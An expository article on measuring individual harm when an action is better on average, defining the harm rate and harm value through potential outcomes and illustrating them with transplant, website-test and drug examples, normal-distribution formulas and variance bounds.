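# Harm to individuals when one action is better on average: the harm rate and the harm value

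## What does it take to say that an action made someone worse off?

An action can give better results on average than its alternative and still leave some people worse off than the alternative would have. For example, a drug that adds a year of life on average may shorten the life of one patient in five. The harm rate is the share of people whom the action leaves worse off, and the harm value is the expected size of their loss. Li, Wu and Shi (2026), in *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, present both measures for reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns which action to take in which situation. The ideas behind them are older and come from statistics, economics and philosophy. Both measures depend on comparing what happened to a person with what would have happened to the same person under the alternative.

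### One patient, two treatments

Van Buuren's *8.2 Problem of causal inference* describes a patient called Joyce, who lives for another four years on the standard treatment. She would have died after one year if she had received a new surgery instead.

We write a for the surgery and a' for the standard treatment, which is here the reference action, the one we compare a with. Joyce's two potential outcomes, in years of life, are Y(a) = 1 and Y(a') = 4. Larger outcomes are better throughout. Her outcome difference is D = Y(a) − Y(a') = −3. D is negative, so the surgery would harm Joyce, shortening her life by three years.

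This idea of harm is narrower than the everyday one. If a patient dies on the operating table but would have died that day anyway, the surgery did not make her worse off. A patient who lives ten happy years after an operation may have lost five years, if she would have lived fifteen without it. How she felt before the treatment doesn't matter, because the comparison is between what happens after one action and what would have happened after another. *Statistics and Causal Inference* (Holland, 1986) stresses that the effect of a cause is always relative to another cause.

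When she chooses, Joyce's doctor knows Joyce's age, diagnosis and test results, but not D. All such information known before the choice makes up the state X, and x stands for one particular state. Two patients in the same state can still have quite different potential outcomes, because the state never includes everything that affects how a patient will respond.

Jerzy Neyman applied this way of thinking to randomised experiments in 1923, and Donald Rubin extended it in the 1970s to observational studies, in which the investigators do not assign the treatment.

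### The outcome nobody sees

If Joyce gets the standard treatment, her doctor will see the four-year outcome but never the one-year outcome. Nobody can observe both Y(a) and Y(a') for the same person, so nobody can observe D. Holland called this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference. As van Buuren puts it, at least half of the information needed to calculate D is missing, and before treatment all of it is.

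Holland stressed the word "observe" because people sometimes have good grounds for believing that they know both values. In his example, someone who flicks on a light switch and sees the lamp light up feels sure that the room would otherwise have stayed dark, because it was dark a moment before. That confidence assumes that the room's response to each switch position does not change over time and that the earlier measurement did not affect the later one. Someone who had seen the light flickering all evening would not be so sure.

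In a medical crossover experiment, one person receives both treatments in turn. *Causal Inference* (Hernán and Robins, 2024) gives three conditions under which such an experiment yields an individual effect: the earlier treatment has no lasting influence, the treatment effect is the same in both periods, and the outcome without treatment is the same in both periods. A quick-acting drug for a stable complaint might come close to meeting these conditions. A heart transplant cannot meet them because it is irreversible, and neither can any treatment when the outcome being studied is death. Crossover experiments therefore can't be used for many of the decisions in which people worry most about harm.

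### What a randomised trial can recover

Statisticians cannot observe the individual effect, D, for any one person, so they use two averages. The average effect overall is the mean of D across everybody. The average effect given the state, Δ(x), is the mean of D among people in state x.

Hernán and Robins invented an example with twenty members of Zeus's extended family, in which the action is a heart transplant and the reference action is no transplant. Because the example is invented, they can write down both potential outcomes for everyone. The state is whether a person is in critical condition beforehand. These are the counts for each state and pair of outcomes.

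| | Not critical | Critical | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survives either way | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Dies either way | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Survives only with the transplant | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Survives only without it | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Number of people | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| Survivors if all have the transplant | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Survivors if none has it | 6 | 4 | 10 |

Ten people survive whether everybody has a transplant or nobody does, so the average effect is zero. It is also zero within each group, critical patients and the rest. Yet the transplant kills six people who would have lived without it, including Zeus, and saves six who would have died. Knowing whether a patient is critical does not help a doctor tell who would be killed from who would be saved.

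Holland had warned that if effects vary widely from person to person, the average may be irrelevant to the one person of interest, however carefully someone estimates it. He also proposed a partial check on whether the effect is the same for everyone, which is to split the population into groups and compare their average effects. The effect is not constant if the averages differ, and a constant effect may be plausible if they agree. But the check can miss variation within groups. In the transplant family, the two groups have exactly the same average effect, yet the effect on twelve of the twenty people differs from that average.

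The averages do have one great advantage, which is that a randomised trial can recover them. The reason is a piece of arithmetic. The mean of a difference equals the difference of the means:

E[D] = E[Y(a)] − E[Y(a')]

The left side involves both outcomes for each person, while the right side requires only the mean of Y(a) and the mean of Y(a'), which can come from different groups of people.

Randomising who gets action a, for example by tossing a coin, makes those people a random sample of the whole population. In a large trial, their outcomes therefore have the same distribution that Y(a) would have if everyone got action a. Hernán and Robins compare a potential outcome to a person's genetic make-up because both exist before the coin is tossed, and the result of the toss doesn't depend on either. They also imagine a trial in which 30% of the treated and 60% of the untreated die. If the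 assistants had mixed up the groups and treated the wrong one, the death rates would still have been 30% among the treated and 60% among the untreated.

A trial of this kind gives the whole distribution of Y(a) and the whole distribution of Y(a'), including the means, the medians, the variances, and the share of people who live past five years under each action. Running the same comparison within each state gives Δ(x).

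If a coin doesn't decide who gets the transplant, comparing death rates can easily mislead. Suppose that thirteen of the twenty relatives have the transplant and seven of them die, while three of the other seven die. The death rate is 54% with the transplant and 43% without it, so the operation looks dangerous. But two thirds of the critical patients died whether or not they had the transplant, as did a quarter of the other patients. The overall death rate was higher with the transplant only because nine of the twelve critical patients had it, compared with four of the eight others.

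### Four assumptions

Comparing like with like within each state gives the right averages only under four assumptions, which most of the literature on harm takes for granted.

If A is the action a person actually received, then their observed outcome Y equals Y(A), the potential outcome of that action. Statisticians call this consistency. It can fail when one label covers several different actions. For example, if Zeus would survive a transplant by Asclepios but die after one by Hygieia, then "his outcome with a transplant" has no single value.

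We assume no interference between people, meaning that what happens to one person does not depend on which action another receives. This assumption is doubtful for vaccines, because my neighbour's injection protects me, and for schooling, because pupils learn from one another. If it fails, we would have to define a separate potential outcome for Joyce for every combination of actions that everyone else could receive.

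One assumption is that, among people in the same state, no unmeasured factor affects both which action they receive and how they fare. Suppose surgeons prefer to give hearts to non-smokers and the records do not mention smoking. Even among patients in the same recorded condition, those with transplants would then tend to do better for a reason unrelated to the transplant. Assigning the action by coin toss rules out such common causes. In an observational study, investigators have to assume there are none, and they cannot check this from the data.

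The overlap assumption, also called positivity, is that every action has some chance of being taken in every state. If surgeons never operate on patients over ninety, the records contain no information about how such patients fare under surgery. Unlike the previous assumption, overlap concerns only things that are recorded.

Hernán and Robins explain that consistency, positivity and the absence of unmeasured common causes hold by design in an ideal randomised trial. They assume the absence of interference separately, because randomisation does not stop one person's treatment from affecting another person. Even when all four conditions hold, a large trial does not reveal the harm rate. Li and colleagues, who assume consistency and the absence of unmeasured common causes, point out that the harm rate also depends on the joint distribution of the potential outcomes, meaning how Y(a) and Y(a')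 occur together in the same people.

### The same trial, two different populations

Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, gives the simplest case. A company runs an A/B test, a randomised trial of two versions of a website, and finds that half of the users shown each version click. A click counts as a success, a is the new version, and a' is the old one. Two populations of 100 users fit this result exactly.

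In one of them, the change affects nobody:

| | Succeeds under a | Fails under a | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds under a' | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Fails under a' | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

In the other, it affects everybody, helping half and hurting half:

| | Succeeds under a | Fails under a | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds under a' | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Fails under a' | 50 | 0 | 50 |
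| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

The test can measure only the totals along the edges, which are the separate distributions of Y(a) and Y(a'). The four cells in the middle are the joint distribution. Filling them in requires knowing what the users who saw the new version would have done with the old one.

In an intermediate population with 25 users in each cell, the edges stay the same and a quarter of the users are harmed. Kallus uses this case to show that an average effect of zero is compatible with a good deal of harm. Running the test on ten million users would determine the edges to several decimal places, but it would not show how the users are divided among the cells. Information about the state can narrow the possibilities, but the edges usually still don't determine the cells within each state.

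The average effect escapes the problem only because it is a mean. The variance of D does not escape, and it shows where the missing piece sits:

Var(D) = Var(Y(a)) + Var(Y(a')) − 2 Cov(Y(a), Y(a'))

With success counted as 1 and failure as 0, each variance on the right is 0.25 in both populations, and the trial can estimate it. The covariance, which measures how far the two outcomes rise and fall together, is 0.25 in the population where nobody is affected and −0.25 in the one where everybody is. The variance of D is therefore 0 in the first population and 1 in the second. As Hernán and Robins note, no trial can estimate that covariance, because doing so would require observing both outcomes for the same person.

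The discussion so far has treated potential outcomes as fixed facts about a person, but they may depend on chance. Hernán and Robins also consider a Zeus who has a 90% chance of dying with the transplant and a 10% chance of dying without it. This changes nothing for average effects in a large population. It does matter for harm, because the gap in the two tables can now arise within a single person. Even complete knowledge of Zeus's two risks would not determine the probability that the transplant harms him. If independent chances determine his outcome under each action, the probability that he would die with the transplant and live without it is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, and the probability that the transplant would save him is 1%. If one hidden fact about his heart determines both outcomes, the figures could be 80% and zero. These results are close because the two risks are so lopsided. With a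 50% risk under each action, the difference can be much larger. Independent chances give a 25% probability of harm, while a single hidden fact could give anything from zero to 50%.

Kallus concludes that a change with no average effect is not necessarily harmless. The same is true of a change that does some good on average. In an invented example from Li and colleagues, four patients face a choice between surgery and medication. In one of the states they pass through, their outcomes total 12 with surgery and 11 with medication, so surgery is better on average, but it leaves two of the four worse off than medication would have. We can count those two because the example gives both outcomes for every patient. A hospital sees only one outcome per patient, but it still has to ask how often, and how badly, the treatment that is better on average makes people worse off.

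## How are the harm rate and the harm value defined?

Li and colleagues define both measures for the people in one state, x, by comparing what action a does for them with what the reference action a' would have done. The harm rate is the probability that the outcome difference, D = Y(a) − Y(a'), is negative:

HR(x; a, a') = Pr(Y(a) − Y(a') < 0 | X = x)

The vertical bar restricts the calculation to people whose state is x. The probability is a share of a population, so a harm rate of 0.2 means action a leaves one in five people in that state worse off than action a' would have.

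The harm value is the expected loss:

HQ(x; a, a') = E[(Y(a') − Y(a)) · 1{Y(a) < Y(a')} | X = x]

The term 1{…} equals 1 if the condition in braces is true and 0 if it is false. Someone who gets 2 from a and would have got 5 from a' contributes a loss of 3, while someone who does at least as well under a as under a' contributes 0. An equivalent, shorter expression is E[max(0, Y(a') − Y(a)) | X = x]. Swapping the two actions gives the benefit value, which is the expected gain from a, counting people who do not gain as zero.

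Li and colleagues state their definition for actions a and a' where a does better on average, but the formulas make sense for any pair of actions.

### Four people in one state

Suppose that four people are in the same state and that the outcome is years of life.

| Person | Y(a) | Y(a') | D | Loss from a | Gain from a |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | 9 | 5 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
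| 3 | 2 | 5 | −3 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 5 | −2 | 2 | 0 |
| Mean | 6 | 5 | 1 | 1.25 | 2.25 |

Action a gives a mean of six years and a' gives five, so a is better on average by one year. Two of the four people do worse under a than under a', so the harm rate is 1/2. The harm value is 1.25 years and the benefit value is 2.25 years.

The inequality in the definition is strict, so people who fare equally well under both actions do not count as harmed. This matters most when there are few possible outcomes and ties are common. In one of the two populations that fit Kallus's website test, the new version changed nobody's outcome, so the harm rate would be 100% if ties counted as harm. Because ties count in neither rate, the harm rate of a against a' and the harm rate of a' against a need not add up to 1. In Hernán and Robins's transplant family, for example, the operation kills 30% and saves 30%,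 and the other 40% live or die regardless. Counting ties as harm would not change the harm value, since a tie adds a loss of zero.

Both measures are conditional on the state because the state is what a doctor knows when choosing. In the transplant family, the harm rate is one third among the twelve critical patients and one quarter among the other eight. Weighting those rates by group size gives the 30% for the whole family. The transplant kills four of the twelve critical patients and does not kill the remaining eight, so the one third describes the group rather than the degree of harm to each patient.

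Describing the state in more detail can therefore change the harm rate a great deal without changing what happens to anyone. Suppose a blood test could distinguish persons 1 and 2 in the table from persons 3 and 4. The harm rate would be 0 in one of the new states and 1 in the other. It would still average 1/2 if everybody received a, but a doctor with the test results would have no reason to give a to everybody.

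The harm value averages the loss over everyone in the state, including the people who lose nothing. It follows that

HQ = HR × (mean loss among those who lose)

In the table, persons 3 and 4 lose 2.5 years on average, and they make up half of the group, so the harm value is 1.25 years. The mean loss among those who lose would be a poor measure by itself. It is ten years both for a drug that takes ten years from half of patients and for one that takes ten years from one patient in a million, while the harm values are five years and about five minutes. Averaging over everyone also makes the harm value directly comparable to the average effect, which is a mean over the same people in the same units.

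### Benefit minus harm

Any number equals its positive part minus its negative part. For a single person, this means

D = max(0, D) − max(0, −D)

The first term on the right is the person's gain from a, and the other is the person's loss. At least one of them is always zero. Taking the mean of each term among people in state x gives

Δ(x) = benefit value − harm value

In the table, 2.25 − 1.25 = 1. The identity holds however the two potential outcomes are related, because it is true for each person before averaging.

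A randomised trial can recover the left side, so it can tell us by how much the benefit exceeds the harm. It usually can't tell us how large either of them is. The table is a special case, because everyone would get exactly five years from a'. In a trial with those results, anyone who received a and lived less than five years must have lost by it. Now suppose instead that a' gives four different outcomes, 1, 2, 8 and 9, whose mean is again 5. A trial would show that list of outcomes under a' and the list 2, 3, 9 and 10 under a. These are two of the ways in which the lists could fit together:

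| | Y(a) for the four people | Y(a') for the same people | Harm rate | Harm value | Benefit value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same people do well under both | 10, 9, 2, 3 | 9, 8, 1, 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Different people do well under each | 10, 9, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 9, 8 | 1/2 | 3 | 4 |

If the same people do well under both actions, all four gain a year from action a. If different people do well under each action, two people gain nine and seven years from a, and the other two lose seven and five. The average effect is one year in both cases, so a pairing of outcomes that raises the harm value raises the benefit value by the same amount.

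When each outcome is either a success or a failure, the identity can be stated in shares of people. Mascha and Albert (2006), in *Properties Of Bound Estimators On Treatment Effect Heterogeneity For Binary Outcomes*, consider a new treatment that succeeds in 50% of patients and a control that succeeds in 30%. The share who succeed only on the new treatment must exceed the share who succeed only on the control by 20 percentage points, but the two shares could be 20% and 0%, or 50% and 30%.

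### The cost of not knowing whom an action suits

The harm value can also be written as

HQ(x; a, a') = E[max(Y(a), Y(a')) | X = x] − E[Y(a) | X = x]

To see why, take one person and subtract Y(a) from the better of the two outcomes. The difference is zero if a is at least as good for that person, and Y(a') − Y(a) if a' is better. This difference is the person's loss from a, and averaging it over the state gives the harm value.

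The term with the maximum is the mean outcome if a doctor knew both potential outcomes of every patient and always picked the better action. In the four-person table, this doctor would give a to persons 1 and 2 and a' to persons 3 and 4. The outcomes would be 10, 9, 5 and 5, a mean of 7.25. A doctor who knows only the state and gives everyone a gets a mean of 6. The harm value is the difference, 1.25 years per patient.

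Decision theorists call this gap the expected value of perfect information, provided that a is the action one would choose without the information. No test for deciding between a and a' in that state could be worth more. A test that identified person 3 but missed person 4 would gain 0.75 years per patient. If a were worse on average than a', a doctor without a test would choose a', and the expected value of perfect information would instead be the benefit value of a.

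On this reading, if the doctor gives a to everyone in the state, the harm rate is also the share of patients for whom a was the wrong choice. Kallus calls the share of people who get the wrong one of two treatments the misclassification rate. He notes that when outcomes are either success or failure, giving each group the treatment with the better average also minimizes this rate. With other outcomes, it may not. If a takes one year from each of three people and gives a fourth person ten years, a is better on average by 1.75 years, but it is the wrong choice for three of the four.

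A doctor who chooses the action that is better on average, given everything anyone knows, will still have a positive harm value if patients differ in ways the state doesn't capture. A positive harm value therefore does not show that the doctor made a mistake.

### Counting people and adding up losses

When success is coded as 1 and failure as 0, the only possible loss is 1, so the mean loss among those who lose is also 1 and the harm value equals the harm rate. Much of the early statistical work dealt with binary outcomes like these, for which there was no need to distinguish the two measures.

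Computing the harm rate requires only a ranking of the outcomes, even when there are more than two. *Counterfactual harm: a counter-argument* (2026) uses the example of death, discontinuing treatment and being fully cured. Everyone can agree on the order of these outcomes without agreeing on how much worse one is than another. Computing a harm value also requires a utility function, which assigns each outcome a number consistent with the order.

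Which of two drugs has the higher harm value can depend on the numbers assigned to the outcomes. Suppose death is worth 0 and a cure 100. Drug A causes three in ten patients to discontinue treatment who would otherwise have been cured, and drug B kills two in ten who would otherwise have discontinued. Neither drug makes anyone else worse off. The harm rates are 30% for drug A and 20% for drug B, whatever discontinuing is worth. If discontinuing is worth 80, the harm value is 6 for drug A and 16 for drug B. If the disease is usually fatal without treatment and discontinuing is worth only 20, the harm value is 24 for drug A and 4 for drug B.

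The average effect needs a scale, just as the harm value does. Anyone who says that a is better than a' on average, for outcomes with more than two levels, has already assigned numbers to those outcomes. The harm value uses the same numbers and requires no further judgement, so the harm rate is the safer measure only where people are unwilling to take averages.

The harm rate treats all losses alike, whatever their size. A drug that shortens one life in five by an hour has the same harm rate as one that shortens one life in five by twenty years. The problem gets worse as measurement gets finer. If the outcome is blood pressure measured to several decimal places, almost nobody has exactly the same value under both actions, and a patient counts as harmed even if their pressure would have been better under the other action by an amount too small to matter.

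One remedy is to count only losses above some threshold, but someone then has to justify the threshold. Kallus defines his measure for any cut-off, δ, as the share of people with D below δ. The harm rate is the case where δ is zero. In the four-person table, lowering δ from zero to −2.5 reduces the share from 1/2 to 1/4, because only person 3, who loses three years, still counts.

The harm value avoids choosing a threshold by using all of them at once. If we take the share of people who lose more than t and add it up over every possible t, we get

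HQ(x; a, a') = ∫₀^∞ Pr(D < −t | X = x) dt

In the table, half the people lose more than t when t is below 2, a quarter do when t is between 2 and 3, and nobody does when t is above 3. The total is 2 × 1/2 + 1 × 1/4 = 1.25, as before.

The harm value, in turn, does not show how the losses are distributed. A harm value of 1.25 years could mean that half the patients lose 2.5 years each, or that one in forty loses 50 years. Reporting the harm rate as well helps, because dividing the harm value by the harm rate gives the mean loss among those who lose.

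### Earlier names for the harm rate

The harm rate was studied before it had that name. According to Mascha and Albert, Gadbury and Iyer derived bounds in 2000 on the probability that an individual does worse on a treatment than on the control, for outcomes measured on a continuous scale. In *Individual Treatment Effects in Randomized Trials with Binary Outcomes*, Gadbury, Iyer and Albert (2004) considered outcomes that are either success or failure. They pointed out that a treatment found superior in a trial may still be the worse one for some proportion of the population, and they thought the possible size of that proportion was crucial for judging the risk to an individual.

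Mascha and Albert called the harm rate the "treatment risk", because patients would not expect to do worse on a new treatment than on the standard one. Seven years later, Shen, Jeong and colleagues (2013) proposed the name that caught on in statistics, the treatment harm rate, and paired it with the treatment benefit rate in *Treatment Benefit and Treatment Harm Rate to Characterize Heterogeneity in Treatment Effect*. They objected that averaging across patients hides differences in response, and that few other measures were available. Yin, Zhou and colleagues (2018) kept both terms in *Assessing the Heterogeneity of Treatment Effects by Identifying the Treatment Benefit Rate*.

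Liang and Wu (2025) also use the name in *Estimation of Treatment Harm Rate via Partitioning* and trace the research that followed Gadbury's work. They say Zhang and colleagues extended Gadbury's work in 2013 to observational studies and to patients whose background information is available to investigators. Kallus, who continued this research, calls the same quantity the "fraction negatively affected". He had companies and governments in mind as well as doctors, and applied the measure to help for unemployed people in France.

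Li and colleagues claim to extend this earlier work in two ways. They allow more than two actions, in an order fixed beforehand, and they add the harm value. However, the harm value had appeared four years earlier in a different literature, where it was called expected harm.

### Expected harm

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, started from the counterfactual comparative account of harm in philosophy, under which an action harms a person if she would have been better off, on balance, had nobody performed it. They turned this into a formula by comparing the action with a default action, which serves as a', and using a utility function, U, to measure how well off someone is.

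Their basic definition applies after the event. A person in state x has received a, and we have seen the outcome y. We do not know what the default action would have led to, so we consider every outcome y* that it might have produced and weight each by its probability, given what we have seen:

h(a, x, y) = Σ Pr(Y(a') = y* | a, x, y) · max(0, U(a', x, y*) − U(a, x, y))

The sum runs over all values of y*. In the four-person table, where utility is years of life, someone who received a and lived two years suffered a harm of 3, because they would certainly have lived five years with a'. Someone who received a and lived ten years suffered no harm.

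To find the harm to expect before acting, Richens and colleagues average h over the outcomes that a might produce. Suppose that utility is simply the outcome, so that U(a, x, y) = y, and that no unmeasured factor affects both the action and the outcome. Multiplying the probability of y by the probability of y* given y yields the joint probability of the two potential outcomes, and the expected harm becomes

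Σ Pr(Y(a) = y, Y(a') = y* | X = x) · max(0, y* − y)

where the sum now runs over both y and y*. This is E[max(0, Y(a') − Y(a)) | X = x], the harm value. If the outcome is recovery or death, it is the probability that a patient dies after the treatment and would have recovered under the default, which is the treatment harm rate.

Richens and colleagues also prove a decomposition theorem, by which the expected utility of a minus that of the default action equals the expected benefit of a minus its expected harm. When utility equals the outcome, this is the identity derived above, but the theorem is more general because utility may also depend on the action itself. Suppose each of the four people considers undergoing a as bad as losing a year of life. Their differences in utility become 4, 3, −4 and −3. The expected harm rises to 1.75, the expected benefit falls to 1.75, and a is no longer better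 on average.

Two imaginary treatments show why it helps to separate the average effect into expected benefit and expected harm. Without treatment, half of all patients die. Treatment 1 cures 60% and has no effect on the other 40%, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Both have a recovery rate of 80%, which is 30 percentage points better than no treatment. But treatment 1 never kills anyone who would have lived, so its expected harm is zero and its expected benefit is 0.3. Treatment 2 has an expected harm of 0.1 and an expected benefit of 0.4. The figure of 0.1 assumes that treatment 2 is as likely to kill patients who would have recovered untreated as patients who would have died.

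Richens and colleagues say that doctors systematically prefer treatment 1. They call their formula the first statistical definition of harm. That claim is too strong if it includes the harm rate, since statisticians had been studying the share of patients who do worse for more than two decades. Unlike the harm rate, the formula measures the size of a loss in whatever the person values, and it can be applied to a single case once the outcome is known.

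### The number needed to harm

Medicine has a much more familiar measure with a similar name, the number needed to harm, which is one divided by the risk difference. Lu, Liu and colleagues give this formula in *Should we prescribe anticonvulsants for acute herpes zoster neuralgia*, as part of their plan for weighing the drugs' benefits and risks. If 50% of treated patients and 40% of untreated patients have a bad outcome, the risk difference is 10 percentage points and the number needed to harm is 10.

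It is tempting to read this as saying that the treatment harms one patient in ten. What the figure actually gives is one additional bad outcome for every ten patients treated, after subtracting the bad outcomes that the treatment prevents. In terms of the two rates,

number needed to harm = 1 / (harm rate − benefit rate)

where the benefit rate is the share of people whom the treatment leaves better off. The treatment in this example might harm 10% of patients and help nobody, or it might harm 50% and help 40%. The number needed to harm is 10 in both cases, because its formula contains only the average result in each arm of the trial. That makes it easy to estimate, but it leaves out the pairing of outcomes on which the harm rate depends.

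The gap is widest when harms and benefits cancel. In the transplant family, the risk difference is zero, so the number needed to harm is infinite, even though the harm rate is 30%.

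## How can an action that is better on average harm many people?

The average effect, Δ(x), is the mean of D among people in state x, and it doesn't measure how much the effect varies between them. A drug that adds a year of life on average may add between eleven and thirteen months for everybody, or it may add eleven years for half of the patients and take nine years from the other half. The second case has a much larger s(x), the standard deviation of D, which measures how far people typically lie from the mean. Li and colleagues point out that a high variance of D can produce a large harm rate or harm value even when the mean favours a.

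### When the differences follow a bell curve

The effect of the spread is easiest to calculate when D follows a normal distribution, the symmetric bell-shaped curve. The mean Δ and standard deviation s (short here for Δ(x) and s(x)) then completely determine the distribution of D, and therefore both measures of harm.

In the formulas, Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable (mean 0, standard deviation 1) falls below z, and φ(z) is its density at z, exp(−z²/2)/√(2π).

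Let Z = (D − Δ)/s, so that D = Δ + sZ. Z is then a standard normal variable, and D is negative exactly when Z is below −Δ/s. Therefore

HR = Φ(−Δ/s)

For the harm value, we average −D over the people for whom D is negative and count everyone else as zero:

HQ = −∫ (Δ + sz) φ(z) dz, with z running from −∞ to −Δ/s

The part of the integral with Δ contributes −ΔΦ(−Δ/s). For the part with sz, note that the slope of φ at z is −zφ(z), so the integral of zφ(z) up to a point c is −φ(c). The curve has the same height at −Δ/s as at Δ/s, which gives

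HQ = sφ(Δ/s) − ΔΦ(−Δ/s)

Li and colleagues derive both formulas in the supplement to their paper. With an average effect of Δ = 1, they give these figures:

| s | Harm rate | Harm value | Benefit value | Mean loss among those who lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.004 | 1.004 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 1.08 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 0.40 | 1.40 | 1.28 |
| 5 | 0.42 | 1.53 | 2.53 | 3.65 |

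If the unit is a year of life, the drug in the last row adds a year on average, but 42% of patients would live longer without it. Those patients lose more than three and a half years on average.

The harm rate depends only on the ratio of Δ to s. A drug that adds ten years on average with a spread of twenty harms the same share of people as one that adds one year with a spread of two, although the first drug's harm value is ten times as large.

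As s grows, −Δ/s approaches zero, so the harm rate approaches Φ(0), which is one half, but never reaches it while Δ is positive. The harm value grows without limit, because for large s it is close to 0.4s − Δ/2. Raising s from 5 to 50 in the table would raise the harm rate only from 42% to 49%, but the harm value from 1.5 to about 19.5.

### Varied outcomes and varied effects

The spread of D depends on both potential outcomes. Let σ(a) and σ(a') be the standard deviations of the outcomes under the two actions among people in the same state, and let ρ be the correlation between the two outcomes. The covariance in the earlier formula for the variance of D equals ρσ(a)σ(a'), so

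s² = σ(a)² + σ(a')² − 2ρσ(a)σ(a')

A trial can estimate σ(a) and σ(a') but not ρ. The value of s ranges from the difference between the two standard deviations, when ρ is 1, to their sum, when ρ is −1. *Can the potential benefit of individualizing treatment be assessed* (2022) proves that both extremes are possible whatever the means and variances in the two arms of a trial.

*Treatment Effect Risk* (Kallus, 2022) uses an example in which both outcomes are normal with a standard deviation of 1, so that s = √(2 − 2ρ). Suppose that a raises the mean outcome by Δ = 0.5. If ρ is 1, everybody gains 0.5. If ρ is 0, s is about 1.4 and the harm rate is 36%. If ρ is −1, s is 2 and the harm rate is 40%. The paper also gives a formula for the average effect among the worst-affected tenth of people, Δ − 1.75s. On average, they gain 0.5 when ρ is 1, lose about 2 when ρ is 0 and lose 3 when ρ is −1.

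A trial would give the same results in all three cases, and those results would look very good for a. For any target outcome, more people reach it under a than under a'. Economists call this first-order stochastic dominance. Kallus notes that a policymaker who preferred higher outcomes and saw the choice as one between two lotteries over outcomes would always choose a.

The spread of outcomes under a single action is a poor guide to harm. Suppose 40% of patients die within a year of an operation, but 90% would die in that time without it, including all of that 40%. The operation is dangerous in the everyday sense and its outcome is very uncertain, but it leaves nobody worse off.

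Two painkillers might look equally safe. Drug a gives half of patients 5.1 hours of relief and the other half 6.1 hours, while drug a' gives half of them 5 hours and the other half 6, so the standard deviation is half an hour for both drugs. If the patients who get longer relief from one drug get shorter relief from the other, then half of them get 66 more minutes of relief from a than from a', and the other half get 54 fewer. The average gain is six minutes, and the harm rate is one half. The losses are modest because s cannot exceed σ(a) + σ(a'), which is one hour here.

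Even an action whose outcome is certain can harm people. Suppose four people would get 2, 4, 6 and 8 from a', and each would get 6 from a. Action a is better by 1 on average, but the fourth person gets 2 less. *Decomposing Treatment Effect Variation* (2016) cites a more general result that Raudenbush and Bloom noted in 2015. If outcomes vary less under a treatment than under the control, people with higher outcomes under the control must tend to gain less from the treatment.

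This matters for reinforcement learning, where Li and colleagues cite methods that trade off expected reward against its variability. A method that evaluated each action only by its own outcomes would favour the certain 6 over the uncertain outcome with the lower mean, and could not account for the fourth person's loss.

### A large spread can harm nobody

When D is normally distributed and Δ is positive, a larger spread always means more harm, but this is not true of every distribution. Suppose that action a makes no difference to 99 out of 100 people and gives the other person a gain of 100. The mean of D is 1 and its standard deviation is about 9.95. A normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation would have a harm rate of 46% and a harm value of about 3.5. Here both are zero because action a makes nobody worse off.

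The same construction works for any positive Δ and any standard deviation s. Let D be zero with probability s²/(s² + Δ²) and Δ + s²/Δ otherwise. Then D has mean Δ and standard deviation s, and it is never negative, so nobody is harmed. A large spread alone therefore does not imply that an action harms anyone.

If D is not normally distributed, a can harm most people even when the mean of D is positive. In a normal distribution the mean is also the median, so a positive mean guarantees that more than half of people gain. In other distributions, a few large gains can pull the mean above zero even when most people lose. For example, if D is −1 with probability 0.9 and 20 with probability 0.1, the mean is 1.1, but a harms 90% of people.

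If we reflect this distribution about its mean, the average effect and the spread stay the same, but most people gain a little and a few lose a lot. All three distributions below have Δ = 1.1 and s = 6.3.

| Distribution of D | Harm rate | Harm value |
|---|---|---|
| 90% lose 1, 10% gain 20 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Normal | 0.43 | 2.00 |
| 90% gain 3.2, 10% lose 17.8 | 0.10 | 1.78 |

The first action harms nine times as many people as the last, but its harm value is only about half as large. We can't tell which of these actions we have from the mean and the spread alone.

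The mean and standard deviation of the individual effect, D, can show that some people are harmed if there is a limit to how much anyone can gain. Suppose a drug adds one year on average and at most ten years for any patient. If it harmed nobody, D would lie between 0 and 10 for every patient, so D² could not exceed 10D. The mean of D² would then be at most 10, and the variance, which is the mean of D² minus the square of the mean of D, would be at most 9. A standard deviation above three years would therefore imply that the drug harms some patients.

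If each outcome is a success or a failure, coded as 1 or 0, the mean and the spread determine the harm rate exactly. D² is 1 for everyone whom the choice affects and 0 for everyone else, so the harm rate plus the benefit rate equals the mean of D², which is s² + Δ². The benefit rate minus the harm rate is Δ. Subtracting one equation from the other gives

HR = (s² + Δ² − Δ)/2

In the transplant family, Δ is zero and the variance of D is 0.6, so the harm rate is 0.3, which matches the count of six people in twenty.

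### The most harm that a given spread allows

Although a large spread does not guarantee harm, a small one limits it. If Δ is positive, then for any distribution of D,

HR ≤ s²/(s² + Δ²)

HQ ≤ (√(s² + Δ²) − Δ)/2

*Improved Semi-Parametric Bounds for Tail Probability and Expected Loss* (Li and Prokhorov, 2024) gives short proofs of the inequalities behind these two ceilings. Both use the fact that the mean of D² is s² + Δ².

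To prove the ceiling on the harm rate, replace every negative value of D with zero. This cannot lower the mean, so Δ ≤ E[D · 1{D > 0}]. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the mean of a product of two variables is at most the square root of the product of their mean squares. The term 1{D > 0} equals its own square, so its mean square is simply Pr(D > 0). It follows that

Δ ≤ √((s² + Δ²) · Pr(D > 0))

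Squaring both sides shows that at least a share Δ²/(s² + Δ²) of people gain from a, so the harm rate is at most the remaining share, s²/(s² + Δ²).

A person's loss is (|D| − D)/2, which equals −D when D is negative and zero otherwise. The harm value is the mean of this loss. Because the variance of |D| cannot be negative, the mean of |D| is at most the square root of the mean of D². The harm value is therefore at most half the difference between the square root of the mean of D² and the mean of D.

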